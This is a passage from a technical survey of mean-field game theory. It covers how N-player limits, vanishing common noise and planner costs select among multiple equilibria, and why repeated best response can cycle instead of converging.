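The two-state alignment game has up to three mean-field equilibria, but the N-player version has only one closed-loop equilibrium. With N players, the number of players in state 1 takes finitely many values, so the Nash system is a finite set of ordinary differential equations. The solution's values are known at the final time, and solving backwards from them gives a single solution. The mean-field system has conditions at both ends of the time interval, which is why it can have several solutions.

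Cecchin and colleagues show that in this equilibrium a player in the majority never switches, so the majority can only grow. Very close to the deadline, the current majority is almost certain to be the final one, so players can't gain by leaving it. Slightly earlier, players can foresee this, so they can't gain by leaving then either, and the argument continues back to the start.

If the players' starting states are independent with mean m₀ ≠ 0, then as the number of players N grows, each player's path converges to the path in the mean-field equilibrium where the initial majority wins. The expected error is at most a constant times 1/√N. Large games therefore do not approach any mean-field equilibrium in which the initial majority loses. For example, with T = 1 and 55% of players starting in state 1, the final mean approaches 0.68, not the −0.11 or −0.53 of the equilibria where the initial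 majority loses.

The constant grows without bound as m₀ approaches zero, because a small population may start with the wrong majority by chance. If 100 players each start in state 1 with probability 0.55, state −1 has the initial majority about 13% of the time. With 1,000 players this happens less than 0.1% of the time. If m₀ = 0, simulations by Cecchin and colleagues suggest that the limit is random, with the population moving towards each state with probability 1/2. The equilibrium in which it stays evenly split does not appear.

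This selection depends on players moving gradually while watching each other. In the one-shot herding game, everybody choosing option 0, everybody choosing option 1 and everybody tossing a fair coin are all exact equilibria for every N, so all three mean-field equilibria are limits of finite-game equilibria. Similarly, Höfer and colleagues report that discrete-time finite games with large time steps can have several equilibria, but that under convexity conditions the equilibrium is unique if the steps are small enough for the given horizon and number of players.

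### Entropy solutions and a fictitious planner

The master equation gives another way to identify the selected equilibrium. Let Z(s, m) be the advantage of being in state 1 when there is time s left and the population's mean is m. For the alignment game, the master equation reduces to

∂Z/∂s + ∂/∂m ( m Z|Z|/2 − Z²/2 ) = 0, with Z(0, m) = 2m.

This is a scalar conservation law. The total of Z over any interval of m changes only through the flux, the expression in brackets, at the interval's two ends. A function with jumps can also satisfy this balance. Such a function is a weak solution, and there can be several.

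The entropy solution is the only weak solution in which the characteristics, the curves that carry the known values at s = 0 to later s, run into jumps and never out of them. This condition ensures that the values at s = 0 determine the values next to a jump. The entropy solution is also the limit of the solutions found by adding a little diffusion to the equation and letting that diffusion go to zero.

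In the alignment game, the entropy solution jumps at m = 0 whenever more than half a unit of time is left. With one unit left, Z jumps from −0.76 to 0.76. The sign of Z always agrees with the majority, so a population that follows it moves away from the even split and never crosses it, just as in the N-player game. Cecchin and colleagues prove that the N-player value functions converge to those of the entropy solution, with an error of order 1/N for starting distributions at least a fixed distance from the even split. Intuitively, this happens because the number of players in state 1 fluctuates randomly when N is finite, which acts like a small amount of diffusion. The proof, however, relies on the majority never losing members.

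Bayraktar and Zhang find the same selection in their game without involuntary jumps, no matter how many mean-field equilibria it has. In the N-player game everyone follows the current majority, so if the population starts unevenly split, the only limit as N grows is the equilibrium in which the population never crosses the even split.

The selected equilibrium also solves an optimisation problem. Imagine a planner who sets the switching rates in the alignment game to minimise

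the total effort − m(T)²/2.

This planner counts only half of m(T)², the players' gain from alignment, while the benevolent planner in the first section counts all of it. The factor 1/2 makes the planner's first-order conditions coincide with the equilibrium equations, so every mean-field equilibrium is a stationary point of the planner's problem. An equilibrium with final mean M has cost M²(T − 1/2 − T|M|) in that problem. In the example with 55% of players in state 1, the costs are about −0.085 for M = 0.68, 0.005 for M = −0.11 and −0.009 for M = −0.53. The N-player game selects the equilibrium with the lowest cost, here M = 0.68.

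*Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* extends this result to a class of games in any number of dimensions. In one dimension, a player at X pays half of

(speed)² + (X + f′(M))²

per unit of time, where M is the average position, and a similar cost at the end. Players therefore want to be near −f′(M), and there can be several equilibria if this target rises steeply with M. *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* considers open-loop equilibria and shows that the average position of the N players is itself the solution of a control problem. This problem is the planner's problem with noise of size σ/√N and a cost correction of order 1/N. Both disappear in the limit, so every limit is a minimiser of the planner's cost. For almost every average starting position, there is only one minimiser, and the N-player averages converge to it. In several symmetric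 examples with tied minimisers, the limit is random and each minimiser is equally likely.

The same paper describes a conjecture that limits of N-player equilibria are always minimisers in potential games. It had previously been proved only for two one-dimensional models, the alignment game and a linear-quadratic game described in the next section. The N-player game generally isn't a potential game even when its mean-field limit is, so one can't simply study the planner's problem instead.

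### A bank run with equilibria that are not limits

Nutz and colleagues study a stylised bank run in which the finite game also has many equilibria. Depositors earn interest at rate r until they withdraw, but lose everything if the bank defaults first. Each expects a default at rate Y + cρ, where Y is a private signal that rises over time and ρ is the share of depositors who have already withdrawn. Depositors do best to withdraw as soon as this rate reaches r.

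At any given time, if a share u has withdrawn, the share who want to be out is

R(u) = the probability that Y ≥ r − cu.

A mean-field equilibrium requires u = R(u) at every time. The slope of R at such a point, α, is the average number of further withdrawals that one withdrawal directly triggers. Nutz and colleagues show that the equilibrium is a limit of exact N-player equilibria if α is less than 1 on a dense set of times, but not if α is greater than 1 over some interval of time.

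The reason is that, with N depositors, k withdrawals form an equilibrium only if two things happen by chance. Exactly k depositors must want to be out when k are out, and nobody else may be so close to the threshold that the last withdrawal would tip them over. Near a fixed point, the first condition holds for 1/|1 − α| values of k on average, and the second holds with probability about e^(−α). The expected number of equilibria near the fixed point is therefore

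e^(−α) / |1 − α|.

If α = 2, at most about 13.5% of large populations have an equilibrium near the fixed point. One example is a game with a tent-shaped distribution of signals, whose mean-field version has an equilibrium with α = 2 in which half of depositors withdraw. In a simulation with 10,000 depositors, about 12.5% of samples had an equilibrium in which roughly half withdrew. If α is less than 1, withdrawals near the fixed point trigger too few others to start a cascade, and large populations almost always have an equilibrium nearby.

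This criterion doesn't carry over to the alignment game. With 55% of players starting in state 1 and T = 1, the response has slope 0.61 at the equilibrium with final mean −0.53, but the N-player equilibria don't converge to that equilibrium. The alignment game has only one N-player equilibrium for each N, whereas the finite bank run has several, which can approach different mean-field equilibria, because depositors can withdraw together in groups.

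If the graph of R touches the diagonal without crossing it, the equilibrium may or may not be a limit of N-player equilibria. For example, suppose that r = c = 1 and each depositor's signal is 2 or 1/2 with equal probability. In the limit, exactly half have the high signal and withdraw. The others are then indifferent, so it is an equilibrium for them to stay. With N depositors, slightly more than half may have the high signal, in which case everybody must withdraw. No sequence of exact equilibria therefore converges to "half withdraw", because even the equilibria with the fewest withdrawals converge to a random outcome in which either half or all of the depositors withdraw, with equal probability.

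Graber's price game with a step function, from the previous section, is at the other extreme. If the average starting position is strictly between 0 and T, its two mean-field equilibria, staying put and moving left, are also exact equilibria of the N-player game for large N, because moving the average far enough to change the price isn't worth the effort for any one player. N-player limits therefore don't rule out either equilibrium in this game.

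### Weak mean-field equilibria

The random limits above show that a list of deterministic flows is too short to describe what finite games can do. Lacker (2018), in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria*, uses a broader concept, the weak mean-field equilibrium. It differs from an ordinary ("strong") equilibrium in three ways:

- the flow μ can be random, even if the game has no common noise;
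- players can base their actions on the flow's past as well as on the time and their own state;
- μₜ must be the distribution of a player's state given the flow's past.

Players still respond optimally to a flow that they take as given, but they may now be uncertain about its future.

Lacker proves that every limit of exact closed-loop equilibria of the N-player games, as N grows, is a weak mean-field equilibrium. This holds if each player's state has its own Brownian noise, the dynamics and rewards are bounded and continuous, and the set of actions is compact and convex. There may be several mean-field equilibria. If there is only one weak equilibrium, as under Lasry–Lions monotonicity, the N-player equilibria converge to it.

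The simplest weak equilibria are lotteries over strong ones, but there are others. One arises in the alignment game with an evenly split population and T = 2. Nobody moves before time 1, when a public coin toss decides whether the population heads for a final mean of 0.618 or −0.618. Before the toss, both states have the same expected cost, so it is optimal not to switch. After it, players follow an equilibrium of the game with horizon 1. Neither possible path is a strong equilibrium, because players who knew the outcome in advance would start switching at time 0.

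Under Lacker's assumptions, every limit is a weak equilibrium, but some weak equilibria may not be limits. Lacker shows that every strong equilibrium is a limit of approximate closed-loop equilibria, but leaves open whether every weak equilibrium is too. Every weak equilibrium is a limit of approximate open-loop equilibria. Both results concern approximate equilibria, so they don't determine which flows are limits of exact ones.

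### One mean-field equilibrium, several finite ones

A finite game can also have more equilibria than its mean-field limit. Cecchin and colleagues cite examples with finitely many actions, by Doncel, Gast and Gaujal and by Carmona and Delarue, in which one sequence of N-player equilibria converges to the unique mean-field equilibrium and another does not.

Punishment is one way this can happen. Suppose that the prisoner's dilemma from the first section repeats forever, that a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as one now, and that there are more than four players, who all cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A defector gets less than 4 once and nothing later, so cooperation is an equilibrium for every such N if δ is at least 1/4. In the mean-field game, one defection doesn't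 change the share of defectors, so nobody reacts to it, and universal defection remains the only equilibrium.

This doesn't contradict Lacker's theorem, because the punishment game has no noise to hide a deviation and each player can change what everyone else does. In Lacker's setting, a single player can also have a large effect on the crowd, but the proof shows that, on average, few players can do so at once.

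### Does an equilibrium that isn't a limit predict anything?

Nutz and colleagues regard mean-field equilibria that aren't limits of finite-game equilibria as questionable in applications, at least when the model is meant to represent a game with many players. *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* similarly calls some of them "not informative" about the true Nash equilibria. One could reply that they are still ε-Nash equilibria. If a player in a population of a million could gain only a thousandth of a typical payoff by deviating, they might not notice or bother.

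The bank run illustrates where the reply is correct. In one approximate equilibrium, depositors with the high signal withdraw and the others stay. If slightly too many have the high signal, the others should also withdraw, but the default rate exceeds the interest rate by only about 1/√N, so they lose little by staying. Exact equilibrium requires them to act on this small difference, and then everyone withdraws. Depositors who have a small cost of withdrawing, or who can't count withdrawals precisely, may well stay.

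However, the ε-Nash property only limits what one player can gain while all the others keep to the policy. In the alignment game, the equilibrium in which the initial majority loses has this property, but only because everyone trusts the others to follow a timetable regardless of what they see. If the majority is still intact just before the deadline, following the timetable is a mistake. The policy can still be an approximate equilibrium because this situation is unlikely, but an exact closed-loop equilibrium must be optimal for every possible count, which rules out the reversal.

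The objection is therefore strongest when players can observe and respond to the crowd, and the reply is strongest when they see little beyond their own state or when small gains may not be worth acting on. In both cases, an equilibrium that isn't a limit may still have some predictive value. Researchers can't yet apply the test to most games because they have identified the limits only in special models.

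## Can random noise single out one equilibrium?

Limits of N-player games are hard to compute because the population is both finite and random. A simpler method keeps the infinite population and adds a little common noise, randomness that affects all players together, such as bad weather on a road network. In some games, any amount of common noise, however small, leaves exactly one equilibrium. Shrinking the noise to zero then shows which equilibria of the original game survive small shocks.

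### A random mean field

With common noise, the position of an agent who moves along a line with velocity α obeys

dX = α dt + σ dW + ε dB,

where W is the agent's own noise and B is the noise that everyone shares. Both are Brownian motions, random paths whose change over a time t has variance t. In an infinite population only W averages out, so the mean-field flow is random. If everybody starts at 0 and chooses α = 0, for example, the population at time t has variance σ²t around a random centre, εBₜ.

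Players therefore have to forecast a rule instead of a single flow. The rule gives the population's distribution at each time as a function of the common shocks so far. Optimality means that, given this rule, α minimises the cost averaged over both noises. Consistency means that the population's distribution at time t is the distribution of the agent's state conditional on the path of B.

### How noise removes extra solutions

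An ordinary differential equation shows why noise might help. Consider

x′ = 2 sign(x)√|x|, with x(0) = 0.

One solution stays at 0, and two others are t² and −t². A solution can also stay at 0 until any time s and then follow (t − s)² or −(t − s)². The equation has infinitely many solutions because the velocity changes infinitely steeply with position at 0, so an arbitrarily small displacement can grow to a fixed size in a fixed time.

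If we add noise ε dB to the right-hand side, each path of B leads to exactly one solution. The noise pushes x off 0 at once, and although x may return, it spends zero total time there. Delarue (2022), in the lecture *Regularization, Selection, Learning*, attributes this effect to the smoothing properties of the heat equation, which make averages over the noise vary smoothly with the starting point even where the velocity does not.

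For small ε, the noise moves x by about ε√t in time t, while the velocity moves it by about t². The noise dominates until the two are equal, at t = ε^(2/3), when x is about ε^(4/3) away from 0. If ε = 0.001, this happens at about t = 0.01. After that, x follows the velocity away from 0. As ε goes to zero, the solution tends to t² or −t², each with probability 1/2 by symmetry, and the solutions that stay at 0 for any positive time do not appear in the limit.

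### A linear-quadratic game with three equilibria

Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018), in *Selection of Equilibria in a Linear Quadratic Mean-Field Game*, apply the same idea to a game. In its simplest version, players start at 0, control their velocity α and minimise

E[ ∫ ½(α² + X²) dt + ½(X_T − G)² ],

so they dislike effort, being away from 0, and missing a target G at time T. The target depends on the population's final average position M. It equals M/r if this lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise whichever of −1 and 1 is closer. The target is thus always on the same side as the crowd.

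Suppose that there is no common noise. Against a known target, the best response is

α = −X + G e^(−(T−t)).

If everybody uses it, the final average is cG, where c = (1 − e^(−2T))/2. In equilibrium, this average must lead to the same target G, so G must equal cG/r, with the same cut-off at −1 and 1. In this game r is always chosen to be less than c, which gives three solutions: −1, 0 and 1. With T = 1 and r = 1/4, c is about 0.432, so the final average is −0.432, 0 or 0.432.

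The players' own noise spreads them around the average without affecting the average itself. Its size σ therefore doesn't appear in the equilibrium condition, and the game has three equilibria for every σ.

### What common noise does to the game

With common noise, players don't know the final target in advance, so their best response uses its expected value given the shocks so far in place of G. Foguen Tchuendom had proved earlier that the game then has exactly one equilibrium for every ε > 0.

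In this equilibrium, the expected target is a function of time and the population's current average. After a change of variables, minus the expected target, θ, solves

∂θ/∂τ + θ ∂θ/∂x = (ε²/2) ∂²θ/∂x²,

where τ measures the time left and x the current average, both on a new scale. This is the Burgers equation from the discussion of crossing paths, with a diffusion term on the right. Diffusion keeps θ smooth, so the current average always determines what players expect.

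If ε is small, the expected target changes steeply as the population average crosses 0. With T = 1 and r = 1/4, while more than about 0.35 units of time remain, the expected target is close to 1 when the average is clearly positive and close to −1 when it is clearly negative. The change happens within a strip around 0 whose width is of order ε². If the average is exactly 0, so is the expected target, but the common noise soon pushes the population out of the strip. Players then expect the crowd to continue in that direction, and their responses make it do so.

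Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom prove that, with probability tending to 1 as ε shrinks, the average moves slightly more than order ε² away from 0 within a time of about ε. It then keeps moving away from 0 at nearly full speed. In the limit, the population follows the equilibrium with target −1 or the one with target 1, each with probability 1/2. This random outcome is a weak mean-field equilibrium of the game without common noise.

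The tie comes from starting exactly at 0. With T = 1 and r = 1/4, all three equilibria exist if the players start at a common point between about −0.50 and 0.50. If they start at 0.1, the average ends at −0.40, −0.05 or 0.47, depending on the equilibrium. The method also covers such starts, and vanishing noise selects only the equilibrium that ends at 0.47, in which the average never changes sign.

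### Three ways to choose

There are two other natural ways to choose among the three equilibria. One is to take the limit of the game with N players. Another is to pick the equilibrium with the lowest cost for the representative agent. For players who start at 0, with T = 1 and r = 1/4, the results are:

| Equilibrium target | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final average position | −0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
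| Extra cost compared with target 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Probability as common noise vanishes | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Probability as N grows | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Vanishing noise and the N-player limit agree because a finite population produces its own common noise. If the players' separate noises are W¹, …, Wᴺ, the average player feels

(σ/N)(W¹ + … + Wᴺ) = (σ/√N) B,

where B is again a standard Brownian motion. With σ = 1 and 10,000 players, the average moves as if it were subject to common noise of size 0.01. As N grows, this noise shrinks to zero, just as ε does.

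The two games differ because each of the N players responds to the average of the others. These averages vary slightly from player to player, which could matter near a point where tiny changes decide the outcome. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom control the error by comparing the N-player equations with those for a slightly altered target function. Their proof needs σ > 0. It shows that the first-order conditions, which any open-loop equilibrium must satisfy, have exactly one solution for each N, but they do not show that this solution is an equilibrium.

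The equilibrium with target 0 has the lowest cost because the population can stay at 0 without any systematic effort and hit its target on average. In the other two equilibria, players make an effort to move away from 0 and still miss the target by 0.57 on average. But each player takes M as given, so subtracting 3M² from everyone's cost wouldn't change anyone's behavior, yet it would give the equilibria with targets −1 and 1 a lower cost than the one with target 0. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom conclude that selection by minimal cost has limited scope. A planner who could choose for everyone would have reason to use it, but players who can't coordinate can't act on it.

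### Noise of the wrong kind

Common noise doesn't always remove equilibria. In the herding version of the two-option game, suppose the baseline advantage a of option 1 is random and everyone sees it before choosing. If a is always smaller than β in absolute value, everybody choosing option 0 and everybody choosing option 1 are both equilibria for every value of a. It is also an equilibrium for everybody to choose option 1 when a is in one set of values and option 0 otherwise, so the common shock adds equilibria. In the linear-quadratic game, by contrast, players move gradually while shocks keep arriving, so they can't use each shock only as a signal to jump together.

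The noise must also affect whatever differs between the equilibria. If the players of the linear-quadratic game have a second coordinate that affects nobody's cost, a common shock to that coordinate makes the mean field random but leaves the three equilibria intact. Adding the same random amount to the cost of both states in the two-state alignment game also leaves its equilibria intact, because the advantage of one state over the other doesn't change.

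In linear-quadratic games where players move along a line, a one-dimensional shock is enough to single out one equilibrium. *Exploration noise for learning linear-quadratic mean field games* (2021) points out that these games have a unique best response to any given path of the average. If players start at the same point, their positions are then normally distributed with a fixed variance, conditional on the common noise, so equilibria can differ only in the average. Cardaliaguet and Delarue give the corresponding theorem for any number of dimensions. It requires the average to enter the costs through bounded, sufficiently smooth functions, which need not be monotone.

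Without the bound, common noise can even destroy an equilibrium. Suppose that effort costs u²/2, the terminal cost is −xM, where M is the final average, and the horizon is 2. Without noise, the only equilibrium takes the average from M₀ to −M₀, through 0 at time 1. With common noise, every player's velocity is the current expectation of M. At time 1, one unit of time remains, so the expectation of M must equal the current average plus the expectation of M. The average at time 1 must therefore be 0. But shocks arrive right up to time 1, and cancelling them would take infinite expected effort, so there is no equilibrium.

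Theorems for costs that are linear in the average therefore need other assumptions. *Infinite-Dimensional LQ Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2026), for example, proves uniqueness when the average doesn't affect the players' drift and enters the costs with suitable signs.

### Noise for general games

In a general game, equilibria can differ in the whole shape of the distribution, and a shock that moves everybody by the same amount can't change that shape directly. *Restoring Uniqueness to Mean-Field Games by Randomizing the Equilibria* (Delarue, 2018) therefore uses infinitely many sources of noise. It labels the players by points on a circle and describes the population by the function that gives each label's position. This function is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a separate source of noise acts on each wave. For a certain class of games whose players have no noise of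 their own, this leaves exactly one equilibrium, without a monotonicity condition.

The drawback of this method is that it changes the game. In the N-player version, each player interacts with the nearest neighbours on the circle as well as with the whole population. These local interactions come from the part of the noise process that smooths differences between neighbouring labels. Cardaliaguet and Delarue remark that this kind of noise destroys the mean-field structure, because it matters which players are neighbours. Delarue expected the small-noise limits to be randomised equilibria of the original game, but left the proof to later work. The method doesn't directly cover games with idiosyncratic noise.

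Finite-state games are easier in this respect, because the population's distribution is only a list of shares. The noise has to keep the shares non-negative and their sum equal to 1. Wright–Fisher noise, which comes from population genetics, does this by moving mass between states i and j with a strength proportional to √(pᵢpⱼ), where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares in the two states. In the alignment game, the mean m then obeys

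dm = (−m|z| + z) dt + ε√(1 − m²) dB,

where z is again the advantage of being in state 1. The noise vanishes at m = 1 and m = −1, where one of the states is empty.

Because the noise is so weak near an empty state, Bayraktar, Cecchin, Cohen and Delarue also need free jumps into any state whose share is very small to prove uniqueness, as Cardaliaguet and Delarue explain in their survey. If the rate of these jumps is high enough and the costs are smooth, the game has exactly one equilibrium from every start in which all states are occupied. The required rate grows as the noise shrinks.

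The common noise also makes the representative agent harder to interpret. If the agent deviates, the agent's state probabilities still sum to 1 on average over the common noise, but not necessarily on every path. Cardaliaguet and Delarue interpret the sum as a weight the agent carries, which reflects how the agent perceives the world.

### What survives in potential games

In *Selection by Vanishing Common Noise for Potential Finite State Mean Field Games*, Cecchin and Delarue (2020) show which equilibria this noise selects in potential games. In these games, which include the alignment game, the equilibrium equations come from a fictitious planner's problem.

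Adding Wright–Fisher noise to a potential game generally destroys its potential structure. Cecchin and Delarue therefore first add the noise and the push away from empty states to the planner's problem, and prove that it has exactly one optimum. They then construct a game with one extra cost term whose only equilibrium is this optimum. As the noise vanishes, the extra term's effect on the players' expected costs also vanishes, and every limit of the equilibria minimises the original planner's cost. For almost every starting distribution this minimiser is unique, so the noise selects a single equilibrium.

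Every two-state game is a potential game, so the result covers the alignment game. From an even split with T = 1, the planner's cost is 0 if the population stays split and about −0.045 if the final mean is 0.618 or −0.618. Vanishing noise therefore rules out the even split, and by symmetry each of the other two equilibria has probability 1/2. This matches Cecchin and colleagues' simulations of the N-player game.

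The linear-quadratic game also has a fictitious planner, whose cost is (r − c)/2 for the equilibria with targets −1 and 1, and 0 for the one with target 0, apart from a constant due to the players' own noise. Whenever there are three equilibria, c is greater than r, so the outer two minimise the planner's cost. With T = 1 and r = 1/4, the planner's cost for them is about −0.09, although each player's cost is 0.28 higher than in the equilibrium at 0. Selection by vanishing noise therefore minimises the planner's cost, which is not the cost of any player. Subtracting 3M² from every player's cost would leave the planner's cost unchanged, because the planner's cost depends only on how a player's cost varies with the player's own position.

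Cecchin and Delarue's theorem applies to the game with the additional cost term. They could not determine the limit without this term, because the noisy game's solutions may respond erratically to small changes when ε is small. Cardaliaguet and Delarue also list the N-player limit for potential games with three or more states as open as of 2022, and describe finite-state games without a potential as very difficult. A finite game is harder to analyse than a mean-field game with common noise because its random fluctuations vanish while the number of players grows, and because a single player who deviates still affects the population. In the mean-field game, the population is already infinite, so only the noise has to vanish.

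## Why can repeated best response fail to settle?

An equilibrium is a fixed point, so an obvious way to look for one is to apply the map repeatedly. In best-response iteration, players start from some forecast of the mean-field flow and respond optimally to it, then respond optimally to the new flow their responses produce, and so on. This can serve as an algorithm for computing equilibria or as a simple account of how people who play the same game every day might adjust. Laurière and colleagues point out that "learning" can mean players adjusting until they reach an equilibrium, as in game theory, or a program improving with data, as in machine learning. Best-response iteration is learning in the game-theoretic sense.

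If the map from a population flow to the flow generated by the best response to it is a contraction, Banach's theorem guarantees that repeated best response converges. Otherwise it may never converge, even if the game has only one equilibrium.

### Overshooting

In the two-option game under congestion with a = 0, the only equilibrium is p = 1/2. If players expect 40% of the population to pick option 1, that option looks less crowded, so everybody picks it and the share is 1. In the next round everybody picks option 0 and the share is 0, and the population keeps jumping between these two extremes. Exploitability is β in every round, the largest value possible in this game. The average of the two extremes is the equilibrium, which is one reason many learning rules average past play.

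Starting at the equilibrium may not help either. Suppose option 1 has an advantage of a = β/2, so the equilibrium share is 3/4, and indifferent players toss a fair coin. At a share of 3/4 everybody is indifferent, so the next share is 1/2. Option 1 is then better, everybody picks it, and the jumping begins. The equilibrium requires players to pick option 1 with probability 3/4, but since they are indifferent, they have no reason to choose that probability.

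Cycles can have more than two steps. Cui and Koeppl test a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the best response is paper if everybody plays rock, scissors if everybody plays paper, and rock if everybody plays scissors. Best-response iteration cycles through these three states and never reaches the only equilibrium, which is about 34% rock, 26% paper and 40% scissors.

Under herding with a = 0, the same process settles after one round. If p is below 1/2, everybody picks option 0 and keeps picking it, and if p is above 1/2, everybody picks option 1. This game has three equilibria and the congestion game has one, so a unique equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for the process to settle.

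### Exact best responses jump

As the section on existence explained, a finite game with unique best responses can satisfy the conditions of Banach's theorem only if one policy is optimal whatever the others do. Cui and Koeppl prove that allowing ties doesn't remove this restriction, even with a rule to break them, such as "take the first optimal action on the list" or "spread evenly over all optimal actions".

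Let U be the map that takes a flow, selects a best response to it by such a rule, and returns the flow that arises when everybody uses the selected policy. The rule selects from a finite list of policies, so by Cui and Koeppl's theorem U is either constant or not Lipschitz. A map that isn't Lipschitz can't be a contraction.

The proof uses the fact that U has finitely many possible values, so any two different values are at least some distance g > 0 apart. If U is not constant, there are two flows ν and ν′ with U(ν) ≠ U(ν′). When the straight line from ν to ν′ is divided into n equal steps, U must change across at least one step, and it changes there by at least g. If U had a Lipschitz constant C, g would be at most C/n times the distance between ν and ν′ for every n, which is impossible for large n.

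The theorem rules out one way of proving convergence, but it doesn't prove that the process fails to converge. In the herding game, for example, the best response jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 1/2, yet the process settles at once. Cui and Koeppl also make this distinction, but think the left/right game suggests that the process fails to converge in many finite games.

Repeated best response must either stop or cycle. After the first round, every flow is one of the finitely many values of U, so a flow eventually recurs, and the process then repeats itself. If it stops, it has found an equilibrium, because the flow reproduces itself under an optimal policy. It must cycle in a game whose only equilibria require randomisation in proportions that the tie-breaking rule never produces.

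In Cui and Koeppl's experiments with larger games, best-response iteration failed to converge in an epidemic game like the one in the first section, with 50 dates, a distancing cost of 0.5 and 60% of the players ill at the start. In another game, taxis choose between two districts, which pay 1 and 1.2 per trip, and many taxis on the same square cause jams. This game has about 2²⁷ states, so Cui and Koeppl approximated the best responses with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the value of each action by trial and error. Over 15 rounds, the taxis' policy oscillated between two modes, as in the left/right game.

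### The slope test

Cui and Koeppl's theorem doesn't cover responses that change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose that players who expect a share p produce a share B(p), where B is smooth, and that p* is an equilibrium, so B(p*) = p*. For p near p*,

B(p) − p* ≈ B′(p*) (p − p*),

so each round multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by the slope B′(p*). If the slope is between −1 and 1, small deviations die out and the equilibrium is stable under best-response iteration. If the slope is above 1, deviations grow on the same side. If it is below −1, they grow and change sides in every round. When the slope is exactly 1 or −1, the test is inconclusive.

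The logit response is a common way of smoothing the best response. Players choose option 1 with probability

B(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D(p)/τ)),

where D(p) is the advantage of option 1 and τ is the temperature. A player who is indifferent chooses each option with probability 1/2, and a player who faces a large advantage almost always takes the better option. The slope is B(p)(1 − B(p)) D′(p)/τ.

Let β = 4, τ = 1 and a = 0. Under congestion D(p) = 4(1 − 2p), so the slope at 1/2 is ¼ × (−8) = −2. Under herding it is +2. The share 1/2 is an equilibrium of both smoothed games, and in both it repels. Here is what happens if players start with a forecast of 0.49:

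| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Herding | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The distance from 1/2 is the same in both rows. Under herding the share moves steadily towards 0.02, which is an equilibrium of the smoothed game. Another equilibrium, at 0.98, attracts every forecast above 1/2. The response has a slope of about 0.17 at both points, so small deviations shrink quickly. Under congestion the share ends up alternating between about 0.02 and 0.98, and neither point is an equilibrium. This cycle is stable, since two rounds multiply a small deviation from it by about 0.17², or 0.03. Every start except 1/2 leads to the cycle. It disappears at higher temperatures, where the response is less steep.

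The slope test also shows why a unique equilibrium does not guarantee convergence. A decreasing response has at most one fixed point however steeply it falls, but if it falls too steeply, repeated best response does not converge. In the effort game with best response cm + b, setting c = −2 and b = 3 gives a single equilibrium at m = 1, but players who start from a forecast of 0 move to 3, −3, 9 and −15.

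When a game has several equilibria, the test identifies which ones the process can reach. In the two-state alignment game with T = 1 and an even start, the response has slope 2 at the even split and 0.47 at the equilibria with final means of 0.618 and −0.618. Starting from a forecast of 0.1, iteration gives 0.17, 0.27 and 0.38, and eventually reaches 0.618. In this case best-response iteration does not settle at the even split, and neither do large finite games.

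But the two criteria can conflict. If 55% of the players start in state 1, the equilibrium with final mean −0.53 has slope 0.61, so it is stable under best-response iteration, which reaches it from any forecast below about −0.11. Large finite games, in which players watch the majority, never approach this equilibrium. Under best-response iteration, players forecast a whole path and revise their plans only between rounds, so nothing they see during play can correct a forecast that the majority state will change.

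### A second meaning of stability

In best-response iteration, players replay the game and change their forecasts between rounds. Stability can also refer to a single play of an infinite-horizon game, in which all players foresee the population flow correctly, so nobody is learning. The question is then whether a population that starts away from a stationary equilibrium approaches it over time. Höfer and Soner (2024), in *Synchronization Games*, call a stationary equilibrium stable if every equilibrium flow converges to it.

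They answer the question for an infinite-horizon version of Bayraktar and Zhang's two-state game. The cost of being in a state is now κ times the share of the population in the other one, so κ measures the wish to conform, and players discount future costs at rate ρ. As before, η is the rate of involuntary jumps, m the mean state of the population and z the advantage of being in state 1. Then

z′ = (ρ + 2η) z + z|z|/2 − κm,
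m′ = z − (2η + |z|) m.

Without the terms in ρ, η and κ, these are the equations of the alignment game. There is no final date, so z has no final condition. Höfer and Soner prove that the equilibria are exactly the bounded solutions. The initial mean m(0) is given, but z(0) depends on what players expect.

The argument behind the threshold of 1/2 in Bayraktar and Zhang's game carries over. If players expect a small imbalance m to last forever, their responses sustain an imbalance of about (κ/κ_c) m, where

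κ_c = 2η(ρ + 2η).

κ/κ_c is the slope of the response to a constant forecast. Above κ_c there are two more stationary equilibria, each with a majority in one state. With κ = 1 and no discounting, the critical case is η = 1/2, as in their game.

What happens over time near the even split depends on the growth rates λ of small deviations, which solve

λ² − ρλ + κ − κ_c = 0.

If κ is below κ_c, one root is negative and the other positive. Since z(0) is free, it can take the one value that keeps the solution bounded for a given m(0), and that solution converges to the even split. Most starting values of (z, m) lead away from the even split, so an engineer would usually call it unstable. If κ is above κ_c, both roots have positive real parts, so no expectations can bring an unbalanced population back to the even split.

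| Strength of conformity | Stationary equilibria | Equilibrium flows with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| κ < κ_c | even split | one from each start, converging to the even split |
| κ_c < κ < κ_c + ρ²/4 | even split and two majorities | one from each uneven start, converging to the majority on its own side |
| κ > κ_c + ρ²/4 | even split and two majorities | many from starts near the even split, spiralling outwards before they settle on a majority |

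For example, with η = 1/2 and ρ = 1, κ_c is 2. If κ = 4, a majority equilibrium has about 71% of the players in one state. Near the even split, λ = 0.5 ± 1.32i, so a full turn of the spiral takes about 4.75 units of time, during which the deviation grows roughly elevenfold. The majority changes sides twice in each turn, and players start moving before each change because they foresee it.

This is a potential game, so it has a fictitious planner. Höfer and Soner find that with discounting, the planner sometimes still selects the even split when κ is above κ_c. The flow that minimises the planner's cost can therefore be one that no population starting slightly off balance would approach.

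### Cycles that everyone foresees

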